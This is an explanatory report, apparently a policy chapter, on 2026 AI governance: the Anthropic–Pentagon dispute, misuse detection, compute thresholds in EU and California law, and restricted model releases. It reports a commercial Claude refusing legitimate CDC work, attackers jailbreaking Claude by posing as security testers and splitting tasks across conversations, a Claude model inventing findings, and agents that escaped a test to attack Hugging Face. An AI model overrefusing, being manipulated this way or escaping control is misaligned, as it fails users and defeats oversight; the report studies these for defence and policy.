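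A company could instead train the model to refuse, which would be harder for a customer to ignore but could block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Building limits into the model also gives the Pentagon a stronger legal case for excluding the supplier, because the majority in the appeals ruling pointed to Anthropic's influence over each new version of Claude as a source of the risk.

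The government can also turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal was "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's terms could not bind OpenAI, and the people under surveillance are not party to either company's contract.

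The terms brought the disagreement into the open and gave Anthropic grounds to refuse a use it thought dangerous. But according to Anthropic's evidence, the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller supplier might not survive such a loss, so it would have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon asked.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Michael raised a practical worry, saying Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

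Much of this is persuasive. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and a supplier that forbids surveillance now could later forbid something reasonable. The California judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms.

A limit of "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a court brief that existing law does not adequately protect people when agencies apply AI to the huge datasets they already hold. If they are right, some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent is lawful, and the spokesman's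 assurance would not rule it out.

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Government review of models before release would not cover those uses, because the government would be checking the versions released to the public while using others itself. Congress could pass legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind every agency, whichever supplier it used. Elected representatives would set these limits, which answers the best objection to a company's veto. Someone outside each agency would still need access to its records to check that it obeyed the limits, as the external auditors had in Rotterdam.

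## AI companies that look for misuse on their own services

Anthropic can examine how ordinary customers use Claude, although it could not read the Pentagon's prompts. A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request, so it can search the records for misuse and close the accounts responsible.

### From a flagged request to a ban

The search usually starts with a classifier, often a small AI model, that scores requests and answers for signs of prohibited activity. The company can set it to block a request immediately or flag the account for review. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, in real time on its most capable models. Classifiers can cover millions of conversations, but they have little information beyond the text.

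The company also looks for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, device or internet address. Shared habits can also suggest that accounts belong to the same group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a set of accounts that prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly during mainland office hours, and drafted emails from supposed employees of one Hong Kong consultancy. Links are harder to find when attackers disguise their location or buy access from a reseller who mixes many customers' traffic.

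Human investigators then read the conversations and compare them with outside evidence, such as social media posts. They can often recognise a purpose that no single request reveals. Sometimes the purpose is obvious, as when a few workers in a Cambodian romance-scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Investigators know much less about what happens outside the service. The network's messages suggested that it was working on hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

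If the investigators confirm the misuse, the AI company bans the accounts and may warn the victims, the police or other companies. The warning can matter more than the ban, because a victim that learns of a break-in can shut the attacker out, while a ban takes away just one of the attacker's tools.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

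People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

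The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. Over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began developing earlier warnings for autonomous attacks. Detection cut the campaign short but did not prevent every break-in. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

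Security researchers criticised the report for its lack of evidence. Anthropic named no victims and gave no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could look for in their systems. It published no evidence for its attribution to China and did not explain whether the 80–90% referred to requests, tasks or hours. The company also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Claude to security teams and used the report to encourage them to adopt AI.

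These objections cast more doubt on the attribution than on Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic had records of what Claude did, and it based its estimate partly on a pace of several operations per second, which no human could match by hand. It had a less direct view of who was giving the orders. Anthropic also reported failures that would not help it advertise Claude. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

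Anthropic has since published more information that outsiders can check. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, lists technical indicators for several cases. One case, a Russian espionage campaign, involved an attack through hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft had described independently in July. Some readers remained unconvinced, and The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

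### What the 2026 threat reports describe

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

OpenAI's reports this year have dealt largely with scams and covert propaganda. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. In August the company banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in October OpenAI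 exposed a Russian front organisation in Latin America and an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

AI seems to have done little to make propaganda more persuasive. In the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google found that AI had created no "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the text. The Russian operators in the October case used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. OpenAI still gave their operation its highest impact rating to date, so a campaign can be serious even if it uses AI mostly for internal reports.

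### Faster attackers or more capable ones

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The group behind the 2025 campaign relied mainly on open-source tools, and Claude let it use them faster and against more targets at once. A state agency with many skilled staff gains mostly speed, but that speed can let someone working alone carry out a whole class of attacks they otherwise couldn't.

In spring 2026, for example, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic estimates that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but nobody can observe what the activist would have managed without AI.

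Companies have found a few cases in which AI helped people discover or exploit previously unknown software flaws. Google's May report describes criminals with a zero-day exploit, which attacks software through a flaw its maker doesn't know about. The exploit let them skip the second step of a two-step login, though they still needed a valid password. Google concluded that an AI model had helped develop it, partly because the code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. The company did not think the model was its own Gemini. It worked with the software's maker to close the flaw, which may have prevented a mass attack. Anthropic also found that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, had used Claude to discover several unknown flaws in a major security product.

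The UK AI Security Institute found that most chatbot answers about fraud were no better than a web search, but it tested the models on giving advice. In many of the 2026 hacking cases, AI agents did the work themselves. Google reported in the November edition of its tracker that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to frameworks in which several agents act autonomously.

Guru and colleagues provide the best figures on how attackers' use of AI is changing. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the users, 69% had asked for help preparing attack tools, mainly malware. Only 6.5% had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is a sign of a live break-in.

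Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk by adding up the user's apparent threat, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Better detection may explain part of this rise. The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail about, so the figures don't represent all the hackers Anthropic banned or those it missed.

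The hackers described in Anthropic's September report used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none of their hacking on its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which had extra safeguards. Restricting only the strongest models would therefore not have stopped these attacks, although the extra safeguards may be why the attackers avoided those models.

### Why most flags would be wrong

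Classifiers face the same problem as face recognition in shops: when offenders are rare, most alerts are false. Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a model and that one in 100,000 is malicious, or 1,000 in total. A classifier that detects 99% of malicious conversations will catch 990. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

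990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%.

If an investigator needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all will take more than 1,000 working days. If a company automatically banned the user behind every flagged conversation, it would be acting on about 100 honest conversations for each malicious one.

Catching more misuse would hardly help, because a classifier that caught every malicious conversation would find only ten more. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but to make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. That is difficult in cybersecurity, where thousands of people legitimately write attack code to test their own defences. Anthropic has a verification programme for some of these cases, so that security professionals can keep using its models for work that would otherwise look suspicious. The programme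 reduces false alarms, but honest users have to prove who they are, which is easier for an employee of a large firm than for a student or a hobbyist.

### Adding up evidence across conversations

Investigators can also judge whole accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from a million accounts with 100 each, and the 1,000 malicious ones come from 50 of those accounts, with 20 each. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will find virtually all 50 attackers. If false alarms occurred at random, about 155 honest accounts would also reach three flags. About a quarter of investigations would find an attacker, compared with 1% when investigators look at each conversation separately.

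In practice, false alarms are not random, because an engineer whose job is to test security may set off the classifier every day. The method also fails if attackers split their work into requests that never trigger a flag, as the espionage group tried to do. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how well this splitting works and proposed a way to detect it.

Researchers gave nine models two harmful tasks, building a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon, and counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. When they put the whole task in one request, 18.7% of attacks succeeded. Spreading the task over several messages in one conversation raised the success rate to 26%, and using a separate conversation for each step raised it to 37.4%. Some models were no easier to fool this way, but on average the nine models refused less often when no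 single conversation contained the full plan.

To detect such attacks, Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, starts with a list of the parts each kind of attack needs. A phishing attack, for example, needs a fake login page and an email that leads to it. An AI model checks the answers in each of a user's conversations and records which parts those answers supplied. Magnet combines these records into one inventory and flags the user once the inventory contains enough parts of any attack. Lying about the purpose of a request helps the user less because Magnet checks what the user obtained. Harmless conversations and repeated requests for the same part add nothing to the inventory.

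In a test on 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately caught only 44.6% of attacks, though 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet caught 75% of attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct.

That 95% would be much lower on a real service. The published rates come from a test set in which half the scenarios were malicious. Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless ones, or 3.6%. At the same error rate, it would flag about 36,000 honest users among the million accounts in the example, along with 37 or 38 of the 50 attackers. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, but a company would clearly do better to use such a system on accounts that have already raised suspicion than on all accounts.

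Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have broken down into parts in advance. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used a single account, and they suggest linking accounts through payment methods or devices to deal with people who use several. No company can link the accounts of an attacker who gets half of the parts from a competitor's model.

### Banned users and stolen keys

People who lose an account often try to open another. Google found attackers who registered accounts automatically and moved from one free trial to the next. After banning the accounts of another Cambodian scam operation in August, OpenAI also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations makes it harder for the scammers to return, at least until they find new identities or a reseller.

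Stolen API keys are a harder problem. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and charges the customer for it. An attacker who steals one can use the model for free, and the requests appear to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month using only stolen keys. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but it can also interrupt the owner's service, and the thief may have other keys. It would help if customers protected their keys better.

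Attackers can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly used several models, and that the people behind one Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier ban. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The reports also mentioned AI models that the operators ran on their own computers, where no provider could monitor their use.

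That refusal does not seem to have stopped the campaign. But the user kept asking ChatGPT to edit the status reports, which revealed an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI could then look for traces of them online. Monitoring can produce useful intelligence even when a ban achieves little.

### Privacy and what companies publish

This intelligence comes from private conversations. OpenAI's investigators read the scammers' internal reports and messages to victims, and published excerpts with names blacked out. Few people will object to that for a scam network. But people also tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and at the 1% accuracy in the example, a team that read every flagged conversation would read about 100 harmless ones for each malicious one. Grouping flags by account reduces this intrusion but requires keeping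 records that connect a user's conversations over weeks or months.

Outsiders know little about how well the companies strike this balance, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Such cases can show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is or how much of it the company missed. Google released its November findings with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promotes Google's AI security product. The companies argue that publication helps others recognise the same attackers, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic later found an actor whom OpenAI had already disrupted, and the two companies' published reports made the connection visible.

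Anthropic has called for the industry to share more threat information, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already pass some of their findings to authorities. Two older systems show how companies could do this more regularly. Kelley and colleagues describe the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received more than 20 million reports of child sexual abuse material in 2024, and an industry forum that shares digital fingerprints of terrorist content. By early 2024 the forum's database held over 2.3 million fingerprints, which let a platform recognise a known file without receiving a copy of it.

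Fingerprints of known material work less well against AI misuse, because an attacker can have a model write something new each time. AI companies could instead share the payment details, devices and internet addresses of users they have banned. This would make it harder for those users to move to another company. But a person banned by mistake could lose access to every major model, so a shared list would need a quick appeal process.

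US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and legislators could create a similar duty for serious AI misuse. That duty should cover only cases that investigators have confirmed. If companies had to report every flag, the authorities would also receive the 100,000 false alarms and the private conversations of the people who triggered them. A duty to publish how many accounts a company reviewed, banned and later restored would expose far less personal information, and it would let outsiders compare companies without relying on the cases each company selects.

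## Rules triggered by training compute: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

AI companies still largely decide for themselves how hard to look for misuse of their models, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the largest models to do some safety work. The Act combines this capability-based control with use-based measures, which regulate AI in sensitive decisions such as hiring, whatever the size of the model. The duties for large models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but legislators have postponed those for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

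### Two sets of duties in one law

The capability-based part of the EU AI Act relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the potential to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

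The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to get round its safeguards, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

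The use-based part covers "high-risk" uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The supplier of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, document how it works, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The deployer must assign trained staff to oversee the system and must monitor it for problems. Public bodies and lenders must usually also assess how the system will affect people's rights before they start using it.

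A small welfare-scoring model like Rotterdam's would probably count as high-risk under these rules, even though it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A recruitment tool built on a frontier model would be subject to both sets of duties. The model's developer would have to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and the tool's supplier would have to check whether the tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men.

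### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

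Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Only the second model would trigger the systemic-risk duties, although training on a third more text is unlikely to make a model much more dangerous.

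Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, lists the same figure. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens.

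### The postponed duties

The EU changed the Act's timetable through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
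| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show suppliers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would therefore have made compliance much more expensive. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Parliament's *AI Act* press release, one of the two members who steered the law through said they were "pressing the pause button", while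 the other stressed legal certainty.

Critics, including the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights, saw the package as a retreat from existing protections. They object that people already lose jobs, loans and benefits because of faulty systems, and that the delay makes them wait longer for protection. The duties aimed mainly at large future dangers kept their original date.

The lack of standards is only a partial excuse. A supplier can test a hiring tool for bias without a European standard, as auditors in New York do. The lack of authorities is a better reason, since New York's experience also shows that a duty achieves little when officials barely enforce it. But EU governments were responsible for setting up those authorities, so the people the Act was meant to protect are suffering from the governments' delay. They can still rely on older laws, such as the data-protection rules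 under which the Dutch tax authority was fined.

The delay will also affect some systems sold after 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk uses will apply to a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the new date. The exemption covers a whole product line, so if a supplier sells the first copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027, an employer could buy an identical copy in 2029 and neither the supplier nor the employer would have the new duties. Under the original timetable, the duties would have applied from the first sale.

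Many suppliers will lose the exemption because they redesign their products often. It will last longest for simple scoring models that nobody updates, and earlier cases of harm involved several such models. But high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, a deadline already set in the original Act.

### SB 53 in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have legally required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

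Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* reports that SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and applies its strictest duties only to "large" developers, those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach it.

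The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a real and foreseeable chance that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injuries, or that property damage will exceed $1 billion. Its examples include major cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with biological weapons. Almost none of the misuse in the earlier cases would qualify. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025 across more than 22,000 complaints, and even that total is below the $1 billion threshold.

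Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of them. It must review this framework every year and give employees an anonymous way to report risks, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally, according to another article in the same publication.

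Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. From 2027 the emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents, and another state agency will recommend changes to the law every year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

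### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The act also creates a state office that can write detailed rules, so New York could require more of developers without passing another law.

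New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. Because the two states' rules are similar, a developer complying with both can do much of the work once. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that disclosure is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

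### OpenAI and the first tests of SB 53

SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety rules and then binds the company to them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach because companies have much of the expertise and governments don't yet know which rules work. The companies disclose what they do and the government checks their claims. According to the report, this will work only if California has better ways to evaluate models and receives enough information about serious incidents.

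The first public dispute over SB 53 shows how difficult it can be to check compliance. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without those ratings. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

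OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed the models under an older internal framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so for that risk the public got neither a tier nor an equivalent assessment. The missing tiers would have been a minor breach if the older assessments had covered the same risks. The dispute also reveals a weakness in the law, since a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less in its framework.

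In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by AI agents that had escaped from a test. No outside user had misused a model, but the state accuses the company of recklessly testing dangerous models. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

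Those older laws have some advantages for the state. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attorney general is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations would match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The FTC's order against Rite Aid also rested on a general law.

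According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted during the investigation that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, though it had told the public about only 27. SB 53 required OpenAI to report the others only if they were "critical" incidents. No penalty under SB 53 itself seems to have become public.

### Why regulators use compute

A major advantage of training compute over direct measures of danger is that a developer can estimate *C* months before anyone can test the finished model, because it has to reserve chips and choose the amount of text before training begins. A regulator can also check the estimate against the number of chips used and the length of the training run.

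A law could instead apply to any model with a specific dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that this trigger would be risky because developers would have a reason not to look for the ability if finding it brought new duties. A compute threshold doesn't discourage testing in this way. It also doesn't require agreement about which abilities are dangerous, a question AI companies settle for themselves when they write their own capability thresholds.

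But Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. They point to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. Such models tend to do better the longer they work on a question, and this extra computation happens after training. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably below even the EU's lower threshold. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task without any of them crossing a threshold.

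Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a stronger one, creates a larger gap. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, generates a trillion tokens of answers. Its own training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token instead of the six needed in training. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on those answers adds 6 × 10^22. Even if the second developer has to count the compute used to generate the answers, as the AI Act's recitals suggest, its total is about a fifth of the EU's threshold. The small model won't match the large one in everything, but it may come close in the skill its developer cares about.

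Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10^24 in three years, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding months after o1 came out.

People also disagree about what to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, which would make training harder to distinguish from use. A company near the threshold would have good reason to prefer whichever counting method gives the lower number.

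These problems make compute a poor measure of danger, but it can still help regulators decide which developers to examine first. The strongest new models will probably stay above the thresholds, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept. The EU can also extend its rules to a dangerous model below its threshold, whereas under SB 53 a model must exceed 10^26 FLOP to count as a frontier model.

### How many models cross the line

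Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. The newest entries on its list date from mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

Outsiders have trouble checking training compute because many developers don't publish it. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the 33 models. For others it estimated compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. Twelve of the 25 models with a figure are within a factor of 2.2 of the EU's threshold. Developers know their own totals, so a regulator that doubts a developer's figure needs access to its records.

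The list contains no image generators or audio models. Epoch AI compares the others with Stable Diffusion 3, an image model that took less than 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Most of the text models that help criminals could also be small. In the UK government's tests on fraud, the most helpful model when requests came with a pretext was a retrained version of Llama 3.1 that could run on a home computer. Training a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold.

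The number of models above the current thresholds will keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If regulators keep that threshold, they will have to spread their few experts over many models that are no longer at the frontier, but repeatedly raising it will exempt models that are just as dangerous as they were when the rules first covered them.

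### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid the threshold problem by regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, which US law regulates partly by size because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can spread. By contrast, regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine stays the same after it leaves the factory.

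Such a law could cover risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a spy steal its training methods, or use an unreleased model carelessly inside the company. SB 53 already partly does this. It uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones, then regulates their security and internal use as well as their public models.

SB 53's duties for large developers depend on revenue, so a new company with billions from investors but no customers would escape them. A spending test would include that company, but it could miss an efficient one that trains a model well above the EU's threshold on a budget far below $1 billion. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

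Ball and Ramakrishnan leave face recognition, insurance decisions and other narrow systems out of their proposal. They accept that some rules on use may be necessary, but warn that these can burden far more people than rules for a few developers. Their example is Texas's 2025 bill HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about access to jobs and services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

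New York City's hiring law has the opposite problem. It is so narrow that employers can decide it doesn't apply to them. The EU's high-risk rules try to avoid both problems. They exempt systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a supplier that claims the exemption must register its system in an EU database. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped that requirement, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused. EU inspectors will therefore be able to see which suppliers have exempted themselves.

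## Holding back powerful models: Anthropic and the US government in 2026

A regulator can use training compute to decide which models to examine first, but compute doesn't show whether a model is safe to release. In 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, held back finished models because the models could find and exploit software flaws.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company wrote that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's skill at this came from its general ability to understand and change complex software, as Anthropic explains in *Claude Project Glasswing*, and the company had not built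 the model specifically for hacking. The skill is hard to remove because a model that can repair complicated code can usually also find what is wrong with it.

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as good. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It needed no legal authority to restrict access, since a company can generally choose its customers. Everyone else, including independent security researchers and small software firms, had no access to the model.

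By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on the same day. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it. That access would last up to 30 days and come before the developer gave the model to any other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

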